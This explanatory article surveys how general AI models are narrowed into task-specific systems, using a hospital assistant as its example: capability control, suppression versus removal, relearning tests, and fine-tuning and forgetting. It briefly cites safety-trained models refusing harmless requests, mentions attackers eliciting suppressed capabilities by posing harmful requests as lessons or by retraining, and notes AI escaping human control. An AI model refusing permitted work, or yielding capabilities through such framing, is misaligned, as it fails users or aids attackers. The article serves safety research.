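# Narrowing general AI models into bounded, task-specific systems

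## What it means to narrow a general model

Narrowing a general AI model means changing it so that it stays competent in one domain and, ideally, becomes incompetent in all others. The process starts with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The domain in which the narrowed model must stay competent is called the retained domain. Its abilities outside that domain are called out-of-domain capabilities, and most of the difficulty is in determining how narrowing has affected them.

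For example, a hospital may want a medical assistant that can summarise patient notes, check drug interactions and draft discharge letters. To keep patient data on its own servers, it starts from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and alter. That model can also write sonnets, explain tax law and write code that breaks into other people's software. The hospital needs none of these extra abilities, and it would much rather not have a model with the last one running alongside its patient records. It wants to keep the medical abilities, remove the rest, and be able to check that this has worked.

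### Weights, loss and training

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in text, cut into short pieces known as tokens, and gives out a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that fix how the calculation runs, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. A training program starts from random values and adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicts. For text the usual loss is

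L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the t-th token in the training text, and the sum runs over all T tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. After each batch of text the program works out which way to nudge every weight so that the loss falls a little, and then does so.

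Pretraining is this procedure run over an enormous and varied body of text. To predict a chemistry textbook, a court ruling and a computer program well, a model's weights must encode something about chemistry, law and programming. No developer lists these skills beforehand, and no part of the resulting file is labelled "chemistry". Fine-tuning repeats the procedure from the pretrained weights, with far fewer examples chosen for a purpose. The hospital might fine-tune on thousands of clinical questions with good answers. The loss would then measure only skill at clinical questions, so any change in the model's skill at breaking into software would be a side effect.

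General models took over from specialised ones fairly recently. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that researchers used to build a system for a single objective, such as playing a game, forecasting the weather or predicting how a protein folds. Training a foundation model improves performance on many tasks at once, and the finished model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt (in-context learning). A developer pays for pretraining once and then sells the same model to lawyers, programmers and hospitals. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent system in any given domain is now a general one, and that people who want a domain-specific model usually fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one, with a few notable exceptions.

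### Reasons to narrow

Cost is the least controversial reason to narrow a model. A standard network uses every weight to process every token, so each time a nurse asks about a dosage, the hospital uses memory and electricity on the model's knowledge of Roman history and cooking recipes. A smaller network that kept only the medical knowledge would be cheaper to run.

The safety reasons are more speculative. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, and may be easier to verify and to understand from the inside. A hospital, for example, might be able to write a thorough test of clinical competence, but not of everything a general model can do. The researchers add that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world, so a collection of narrow tools may carry less risk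 of escaping human control. These ideas motivate their research, but their experiments examine only how to make a narrow network and do not test whether it is safer.

Some policy proposals would make verification mandatory. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to keep anyone from building such a system for 20 years. Its submission to the US government, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), proposes a prohibition called "No Unbounded AIs", under which nobody should develop or deploy an AI system without "a robust safety case" regarding its "capabilities of concern". The submission would also make developers of applications declare their intended purposes and sectors. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that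 it will not use forbidden capabilities. This is a different requirement, since a system can have a capability and never use it. The UK Ministry of Defence, in a definition the World Economic Forum (2025) repeats, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". That definition suits a medical assistant far better than a model with no given application. The Future of Life Institute would also require safety cases for deployment, depending on a system's risk tier. ControlAI's submission leaves the thresholds to a new regulator, so it does not settle what evidence would be enough.

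### From intelligence distillation to capability control

The idea is older than large language models. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what to do if AI systems became able to improve themselves before anyone knew how to control the result. He assumed that nobody would be able to tell what such a system had learned by inspecting it, and that people would use the system anyway. He proposed separating a system's ability to learn from what it has already learned.

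In Drexler's proposal, engineers first have an advanced system rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while still able to learn well from a suitable curriculum. Knowledge takes up a lot of room, and a good learner can regain it through teaching, so minimizing the system's size removes most of it. Drexler's example is vocabulary, which is bulky and must be taught, since even a very intelligent system could not guess the words of Chinese or English. The result is a compact learner that knows almost nothing. The engineers then enlarge it, copy it, and teach each copy one field while controlling exactly what information goes in, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. A specialist in aircraft design would learn about structures, heat and airflow, and nothing about politics or human language. A second distillation could remove its ability to learn anything more, and restarting it from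 a saved copy after each task would keep it from accumulating facts about the world from its work.

Drexler acknowledged that a strong learner can infer things nobody taught it, and he thought the extent of this "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" for informal knowledge of the world. He also acknowledged that specialists that are safe individually may form an unsafe system when combined. More important for the hospital, his scheme adds knowledge to an almost empty learner, whereas present practice, including the hospital's, starts with a full model and tries to remove knowledge. That model's ability to learn from a prompt came from the same pretraining as its facts and sits in the same weights. The word "distillation" has also changed meaning and now usually refers to training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs.

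By 2023 the argument had been extended to language models under the name "scoping". It held that a model used in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge its application needs. The main worry was unforeseen failures. Developers can train a model to refuse the harmful requests that testers have thought of, but they have no examples of the others. A model that lacks the needed skill can't fulfill either kind of request. Developers can scope by whitelist, keeping only the listed skills, or by blacklist, removing only the listed skills. The hospital wants a whitelist. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills from a finished model, usually uses a blacklist.

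Siddiqui and colleagues call the blacklist approach capability control and make it a goal in its own right. It means inhibiting or erasing particular capabilities so that neither ordinary users nor attackers can bring them out. They think developers are mistaken to treat it, as they usually do, as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values, because alignment depends on context. An answer that is proper in a classroom can be criminal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as lessons. A capability limit would hold in every context. For example, the model should be unable to give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever the stated reason. Siddiqui and colleagues also conjecture that most of the performance loss people blame on alignment comes from capability control, but their evidence, that safety-trained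 models refuse harmless requests, is suggestive at best.

The available controls can be sorted into three layers: the training data, the model's weights, and the system around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the filters off, so a hospital that wants limits in the model itself has to build them in through the training data and the weights.

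The most serious objection to narrowing is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove the dangerous part cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues concede much of this. Virology is useful for both vaccine development and pathogen synthesis, and a medical assistant needs some of it. They answer that making a capability harder to access is worthwhile even if removal is imperfect, because most real attackers have limited resources. This seems right, but it obliges a developer to say how much harder access becomes.

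### Three bounds for the hospital's assistant

*Bounded AI might be viable* defines a system as unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capability that would rule out catastrophe. A model that has only ever answered medical questions may still be unbounded if nobody has grounds for saying what else it could do.

Suppose the hospital's main concern is exploit code, meaning programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Its contract with the firm that narrows the model could contain any of these clauses (the figures are invented):

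1. Ordinary use. When staff ask for exploit code in their own words, the assistant produces a working exploit less than once in 300 requests.
2. Any prompt. No prompt whatever makes the assistant produce a working exploit more often than that.
3. Retraining cost. No prompt does so even after someone with the weights has trained the model further, on up to 5,000 examples of exploit code and for up to 100 hours on one graphics processor.

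Each clause implies the one before it. In the bounds below, s(θ, p) is the rate at which a model with weights θ produces a working exploit in response to prompt p, and ε is the highest rate the hospital will tolerate. The ordinary-use bound limits the average of s(θ, p) over the prompts that staff write. The any-prompt bound requires s(θ, p) ≤ ε for every p. The retraining-cost bound requires s(θ′, p) ≤ ε for every p and for every set of weights θ′ that someone can reach by training the model from θ within a stated budget c. When c is zero, the retraining-cost bound is the same as the any-prompt bound.

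They also differ in how well testing can support them. Testers can check the ordinary-use bound by sampling. If they put n typical requests to the assistant and get no working exploit, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, so 900 clean answers would support the clause. This holds only while the test requests resemble the real ones. The any-prompt bound covers more cases than anyone could try, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens. One working exploit refutes the clause, but a long run of failures shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find one. The retraining-cost bound has the same problem, because it covers every prompt and also every way of spending the training budget.

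The bound the hospital needs depends on what access people have to the model. If a vendor hosted the assistant and staff could only chat with it, nobody at the hospital could change the weights, and the any-prompt bound would cover the danger from users. But this hospital holds the weights and will probably fine-tune the assistant again whenever clinical guidelines change. Siddiqui and colleagues note that capabilities developers thought they had unlearned can return by accident as well as by design. A routine update could therefore bring back some of the old skills.

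Narrowing the hospital's copy of the model protects the hospital from its own assistant, including when an intruder has turned the assistant against the network it runs on. It does little to protect anyone else, because the original model is still on the internet and a criminal who wants exploit code can download it. Only a developer who never releases the general version can hope to keep the capability from the public, and then only to the extent that other general models lack it.

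### Suppression and removal

Two models can pass the same ordinary-use test even though a capability has been suppressed in one and removed from the other. A suppressed capability no longer shows in the model's outputs, but the weights still make it easy to recover. A removed capability is absent from the weights, so recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

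Siddiqui and colleagues describe removal as permanent erasure, which would guarantee that nobody can elicit the capability. That demand is at least coherent if attackers can only write prompts, but it is too strict if they can train the model, because a capable network can learn new things and relearn old ones. The second definition therefore uses a fair standard, comparing the narrowed model with one that never learned the capability. Researchers call this model, trained from scratch without the unwanted data, an oracle model. The hospital's oracle would have the same design and size as its assistant and the same pretraining text, minus the exploit code and the articles that explain it.

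A relearning test then fine-tunes the narrowed model on the missing capability to see how quickly it returns. The data, training steps or compute needed to reach a stated score are the recovery cost. With the same test run on both models, the figure of interest is the ratio

r = recovery cost of the narrowed model ÷ learning cost of the oracle model

If the assistant writes exploits again after 200 examples and the oracle needs 20,000, r is 0.01 and the firm has suppressed the skill. If the assistant needs 18,000, r is 0.9 and the firm can fairly say it removed the skill. A ratio of 0.4 falls between the two, where the definitions set no exact cutoff. The result also depends on how well the tester fine-tunes the model, since a better method might need 50 examples where a clumsy one needed 5,000. Building an oracle requires a full pretraining run, which is impractical for a hospital and for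 most researchers working with large models.

Evidence collected by Siddiqui and colleagues suggests that most familiar safety methods suppress a model's capabilities without removing them. These methods include training a model to refuse, training it on human preferences between answers, and adding filters, which are designed only to suppress. Unlearning is meant to remove capabilities, but several research groups have since recovered supposedly unlearned material. Siddiqui and colleagues regard certifying that a capability is absent, and not just unexpressed, as an unsolved problem.

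Even genuinely removing a skill may protect the hospital less than it expects. Suppose the oracle never saw an exploit but is an excellent programmer, and learns to write exploits from 500 examples. An assistant that lost only the exploit skill and kept its general programming would also need about 500. To reach the contract's figure of 5,000 by removal alone, the firm would have to remove much of the programming too. A medical assistant can do without programming, but virology is a harder case because some of the related knowledge that makes relearning quick is medical knowledge the hospital is paying for.

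## Why narrow expertise often needs broad training

The hospital could avoid having to remove skills by paying to train a new network on medical text alone, with no code. Developers rarely do this, partly because somebody else has already paid to pretrain a general model. There is also some evidence that certain narrow skills are very hard to learn from narrow data.

### Learning a hard task from its parts

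Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial task they call compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of ones and zeros. The first few are control bits, which specify a subtask, and the rest are task bits, which hold the data. Each subtask has its own small set of task bits, and the right answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are ones and 0 otherwise. An input is atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are. The answer for a composite input is the parity of all the corresponding task bits.

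Take a tiny version with two control bits and six task bits. Subtask A uses task bits 1 and 4, and subtask B uses task bits 2 and 6. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are:

| Control bits on | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The network has to learn from examples which task bits count, and parity makes this difficult because finding only some of the bits doesn't help. If a network has found three of the four bits in the last row, the fourth can still flip the answer, so its predictions are no better than chance. The loss barely falls until the network has found them all. But a network that can already do A and B has their answers, 0 and 1, and only needs the parity of those two.

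The real experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to pick four bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to pick 16. These counts give only a rough idea of how much harder the composite task is to learn directly, because training does not try the sets one at a time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four atomic subtasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone. None had learned it after two billion examples, although they had seen five times as many composite examples as the first group.

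The networks learned the atomic subtasks first and then the composite one, a curriculum effect that arose even though nobody had put the examples in order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four small parities and the next layer combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer fit this account fairly well, since they took much longer and 19 of 40 succeeded. They still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the broader data must also help in some way that does not depend on one layer using another's results.

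The training in this experiment was broad only in a limited sense, because every atomic subtask was a component of the composite task. The result therefore shows the value of prerequisites but leaves open whether unrelated material helps. Writing a discharge letter also has prerequisites, such as grammar, negation, the order of events and enough arithmetic to work out a dose by body weight. Medical text contains many simple sentences and sums, so training on it alone might teach these prerequisites. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also say that in many domains developers can train a specialist on domain data alone.

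### Training on medical text alone

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text from a single domain, as a check on their method for making a trained model forget everything outside one domain. They took the design of Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about a billion weights, set the weights to random values, and trained it on 40,000 medical instructions with answers. It scored nearly 0%. Some of its replies just repeated the word "the", and others were rows of commas. A second copy, trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, wrote strings of digits and equals signs.

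The pretrained version of the same model did far better with the same amount of mathematics data. The extra training raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 13% to 41%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a developer has to start from a pretrained model.

That conclusion holds for 40,000 examples, which is very little text. Even if each example had 500 tokens, a generous guess, the network would have seen only 20 million tokens, from which it had to learn both English and medicine. The experiment therefore shows that a network needs a lot of text to learn a language, but not that the text has to be general.

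Older biomedical models suggest that narrow expertise does not need broad training. BioMedLM, a model with 2.7 billion weights trained only on biomedical papers, writes coherent English. It scored 50.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, according to the survey *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025). Galactica, which has 120 billion weights and which the survey counts as a general model, scored 44.4%. But the survey also lists Med-PaLM 2 at 85.4% and Med-Gemini at 91.1%, both of which Google made by adapting its general models. These two are also much larger than BioMedLM, so broad training alone can't be credited with the gap.

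Specialist text can be hard to get. Biomedical papers are plentiful, but the hospital's assistant has to read clinical notes, which are confidential. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) lists privacy rules and a shortage of labelled examples among the difficulties of clinical language work, and describes transferring linguistic knowledge to tasks with little data as a central motivation for pretrained models. The best-known attempt to pretrain a large language model for one industry is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter finance model from 2023. Its developers still took about half of its training text from general sources.

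### Systems that were narrow from the start

Outside open-ended text, domain-only training has produced some of the best results in AI. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which do not need training on broad text.

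Leitão Filho and colleagues also built a narrow, or "monotropic", language model called Mini-Enedina. The term comes from a theory of autism in which some people concentrate their attention on a few interests. Mini-Enedina analyses power-transmission shafts using Timoshenko beam theory, a standard account of how beams bend. It has 37.5 million weights, less than a twentieth of the number in Llama-3.2-1B, and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens. A program generated its 60,000 training examples, discarding any that failed its checks. Each example contains a problem in Portuguese, Python code that solves it, and the numerical results. The examples were about 10,000 tokens each, so the model had 621 million tokens from which to learn a very narrow kind of text.

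From easiest to hardest, the three levels of examples covered how far a shaft bends, the stresses in it, and whether it will fail through fatigue. At first, 70% of the training examples came from the easiest level, and the mix gradually shifted to equal shares of all three. This narrow domain therefore contained simpler parts, just as the mixed data in the parity experiment did.

On 6,000 problems held back from training, every output had the right structure and passed the automatic check on its numbers. Perplexity was between 1.08 and 1.09, where 1 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty. At the hardest level, 15% of outputs did not end where they should. When asked about history, literature or general physics, the model repeated tokens and produced nothing coherent.

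That kind of failure would appeal to a hospital worried about hidden skills. Mini-Enedina is in effect its own oracle model for everything outside beam analysis, because it was never trained on anything else.

The evidence that it is a good specialist is weaker. Leitão Filho and colleagues point out that much of each output is standard code and formatting, which is easy to predict and lowers the perplexity. The test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and no engineer reviewed the answers. They also did not fine-tune a general model on the same 60,000 examples, so nobody knows whether training on beams alone gave a better specialist than fine-tuning would have. They expect that a billion-parameter model trained on structural mechanics would beat a general model a hundred times its size, but have not tested this.

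Protein folding, weather and beams differ from a hospital's paperwork in three ways. The input has a fixed form, such as a chain of amino acids, a grid of temperatures and pressures, or the dimensions of a shaft. Developers can get many correct answers from laboratory measurements, weather records or a solver. The system never has to handle input from outside its subject. Driving is less predictable because a car can meet almost anything on a road, but the car's cameras record a great many examples and the output is only steering and speed.

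Suppose a nurse writes that a patient "stopped the tablets after her sister's wedding, no pain since, worried about work". To summarise this correctly, a model has to work out that "since" refers to the wedding, that "no" applies to the pain but not the worry, and that her worry about work may affect when she goes home. No solver can generate a million such notes with correct summaries. The note is about medicine but uses language from the rest of the patient's life, which a model trained only on medical papers would rarely have encountered.

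Domain-only training has worked better for medical text tasks with a more limited output. *PRISM-Consult* (2025) notes that PubMedBERT, an earlier model trained from scratch on biomedical text, beat models trained first on general text and then on biomedical text on several benchmarks. Models of that generation mostly did tasks such as marking disease names in a sentence.

### Specialists compared with general models

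Nearly all the strong medical models of 2025 and 2026 began as general models. Recent comparisons therefore show what medical training adds to a general model, but provide little evidence about models trained on medicine alone. Whether medical training improves a given model is also a separate question from whether the best medical model beats the best general one.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. They summarised the results as a win rate, which reflects how often a model comes out ahead of the others. On the 19 benchmarks that a program can mark, they compared medical models with the general models from which their developers had made them:

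| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

(The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) Medical training helped in three of these four pairs. The comparison with Qwen 2.5 favors Baichuan-M2, because its developers also trained it to reason at length before answering, and Qwen 2.5 had no such training. A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3 30B, scored higher than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its parent on these benchmarks but did better on open-ended questions, at 0.568 against 0.516. For another pair, AntAngelMed and Ling Flash 2.0, the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives 0.552 against 0.517 in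 one place and 0.489 against 0.487 in another.

None of the medical models ranked first. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on the machine-marked benchmarks with 0.663, and GPT-5.2 led on the open-ended ones with 0.639.

Medical training seems to help less as the general model gets stronger. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared the same Gemma and MedGemma models on diagnosis. With 4 billion weights, the medical version was more accurate in most specialties, by 0.241 in nephrology and 0.102 in neurology. With 27 billion, it had no advantage in either of those two specialties. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma 4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B over their parent models, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in its comparison.

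Medical training can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between the best general and the best medical model. It scored 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities, using points taken from physicians' replies. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%, and MedGemma 27B scored only 5.9%. The exact sizes of these gaps are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, marked the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with physicians' scores (0.54 on a sample of 50 cases). Gemini 3 Pro, which led the machine-marked part of Medmarks, scored 18.3% here, below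 Baichuan-M3. But in both studies the best general model beat the best medical model. The best medical model also trailed in *BRIDGE* (2025), where MedGemma 27B came 14th of 95 models tested on clinical text.

So a hospital that must run a model of fixed size on its own computers has some reason to prefer a medical version, particularly if the model is small. A hospital that only wanted the best answers would have done better with a large general model. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and general models have kept improving.

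In mathematics the comparison is between general models before and after tuning. Sasaki and colleagues report GSM8K scores for four of them:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 71% | 72% |

The strongest model again gained the least, and even without tuning it scored higher than all three smaller models did after tuning. Some of the large gains may have come from learning to format answers as expected, since the test requires an exact match. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, the same training changed no model's score by more than 0.3 percentage points.

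Michaud and colleagues found that cutting down a general model took much less data than training a small network from scratch to reach the same loss on Python files. This supports starting from a general model when one is available, but it doesn't show whether a Python-only model with enough data would catch up.

### Separable skills or shared reasoning

Michaud and colleagues give two possible explanations for why general models are so capable. A model may have learned many circuits, which are groups of weights that each do a particular job. Or its abilities may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. The first explanation can be called the separable-skills hypothesis and the second the shared-reasoning hypothesis.

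If a general model's skills are separable, a developer could in principle copy its medical circuits into a smaller network and leave out the rest, and a hospital using that network would lose nothing it needed. Better training in mathematics would not improve diagnosis unless both used the same circuits. Without the programming circuits, the smaller network would have to learn programming from scratch, so a system could be both very strong at medicine and very narrow.

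If reasoning is shared across fields, the same ability lets a model weigh five possible diagnoses against test results and weigh five possible causes of a software fault. The firm could remove facts about software, but removing the ability to reason with them would also make the assistant worse at medicine. A strong specialist would be narrow mainly in what it knows. It would learn programming quickly from a manual or a few hundred examples, and the better it was at medicine, the faster it would learn.

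The medical comparisons suggest that answering medical questions depends partly on general reasoning ability. On Medmarks, Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model trained to reason before it answers, scored 0.483. MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same size, scored 0.378, and the larger MedGemma 27B scored only slightly higher than Qwen, at 0.502. Warner and colleagues found that models trained to reason usually beat the ordinary versions of the same models on medical questions, although in the Ministral family the reasoning versions did worse.

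The mistakes strong models make also fit this hypothesis. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of several leading models by cause. Gaps in knowledge explained at most about 8% of them, while 35% to 48% came from failing to fit the facts to the patient, for example by overlooking another illness. When the researchers gave the models medical reference material for a set of new cases, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Weaker models seem to lack facts, while stronger ones seem to have trouble applying them.

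A good objection to this reading is that a newer general model may do better at medicine because its developers trained it on more medical text, not because it reasons better. Its training data may also have included some of the test cases. Of the 38 models that Yan and colleagues tested, 32 did worse on cases published after their training data ended. A cleaner experiment would train two models on identical medical text and add a large amount of code and mathematics to the training data of one. If skills are separable, the extra material should have little effect on medical performance. None of the comparisons above controls the training data in this way.

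In the parity task, the composite skill depended on simpler skills, which a network could also use in other combinations. Real abilities may be arranged like this, with specialised knowledge depending on general skills such as language, arithmetic and step-by-step inference. How narrow a system can be would then depend on how much of these general skills its job requires. Beam analysis requires very little, which is why Mini-Enedina can be useless at everything else. A medical assistant that reads notes and answers free-form questions requires most of them, and so does a programmer.

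## Fine-tuning a general model on one task

Fine-tuning is the usual way to specialize a general model. The hospital's firm would probably try it first, because it is cheap and nobody has to list which capabilities the model should lose.

### How fine-tuning works

The firm collects prompts with good answers, such as a patient's notes and the discharge letter a doctor wrote from them. Training then runs as it did in pretraining, with this update after each batch:

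θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) measures how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give a typical recipe in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained models on general-knowledge questions by going through 12,000 examples twice in batches of 128, which took fewer than 200 updates.

Developers decide when to stop training based only on the task. They either fix the number of passes through the task examples in advance, as Chen and colleagues did, or hold back some examples and stop when the loss on those no longer falls.

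Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. They freeze each chosen weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so the program trains only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The developer can merge BA into W or keep it in a separate file. If BA is in a separate file, anyone who deletes that file gets the general model back exactly, without any further training.

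### What the loss leaves out

The fine-tuning loss is calculated only on the task examples. If two versions of the hospital's assistant give identical answers to all the medical examples, their losses are equal, even if only one version can write exploits. Training therefore doesn't favour the version without that ability.

Fine-tuning a model on one task also changes its abilities outside that task, because they use many of the same weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, demonstrated this with a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. For even digits, the network can score perfectly by always answering "4" or by spreading its answers over all five even digits. Some of these equally accurate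 solutions reduce the network's ability to recognise clothing much more than others.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities during new training "catastrophic forgetting". They usually consider it a problem, but a hospital that wants a narrow model might welcome it.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a program marks them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Written side by side, the losses are

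L_supervised = −E[log π(y | x)], with y from the supplied answers

L_reinforcement = −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], with y from the model itself

where E means an average, π is the model, x a prompt, y an answer, and A(x, y) a measure of how much better that answer scored than the model's other answers to the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained models on one skill at a time and measured the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. The supplied answers came from a larger Llama model.

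| Model and method | After training on instruction following | After general knowledge | After arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, supervised | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, supervised | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, reinforcement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Supervised training harmed conversational ability even more in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles.

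Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original behavior. They measure this on prompts from the new task using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because the model learns only from answers it was already fairly likely to write. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models. The researchers also worked out which digit labels would move the network least while remaining perfectly accurate. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

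The explanation is weaker for language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning moved further from its starting point than a supervised one, yet kept more of its earlier ability. Studies agree more closely that the source of the training answers matters. Chen and colleagues substantially reduced forgetting in supervised training by having the current model write new answers before each pass. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers from one Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

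Some of the reported forgetting may come from poor training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) challenges the view that supervised fine-tuning must cause a lot of forgetting, noting that earlier studies often fixed the learning rate or chose it by the new task's score alone. It cites work in which smaller learning rates preserved more general ability at a comparable task score. However, Chen and colleagues had found that with a smaller rate the model forgot less but never reached the same task score, even with more passes over the data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared dozens of settings each for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. The size of that advantage is therefore unsettled.

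None of these choices lets the firm choose which abilities the assistant loses. Raising the learning rate makes the assistant forget more, but it may lose grammar or arithmetic before it loses exploit code. The benchmarks might not reveal this because, according to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting test only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in use.

### Whether forgotten abilities are still there

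A fall in a test score may mean that fine-tuning has removed an ability or only suppressed it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple mathematical case of suppression, in which the model is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, so the model never produces it, even though it is still available in the mixture.

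Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, looked for the same thing in trained networks. They taught a small language model facts about invented people in two groups, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question, such as home towns, into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

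The model answers every home-town question in a similar way, so the early updates pushed its internal representations of all the people in the same direction, towards B's towns. This shared shift made the model answer questions about A with the wrong towns while leaving the differences between A's people mostly intact. As the model learned the new people one by one, the shift started to get in the way, and further training partly withdrew it. The researchers separated the two effects by writing the change in the model's scores for a fact a as

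z(a, now) − z(a, before) = c + v(a)

where c is the average change over all A's facts of that type and v(a) is what is left for the individual fact. When they subtracted c, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, which came from the individual changes.

The researchers repeated the work on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained open-weight model, and tracked its recall of real facts learned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on invented people with random employers and cities produced the same collapse and recovery. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers produced a decline that never reversed, apparently because a product's name hints at its maker, so the shared shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

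Medical text is probably closer to the products, since a drug's name often hints at its class. If so, the hospital's assistant could seem to lose unrelated knowledge permanently while its weights still held most of it. Removing that direction would require the original weights, and anyone who has those can run the general model instead. But Palit and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered lost abilities more easily, with a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples.

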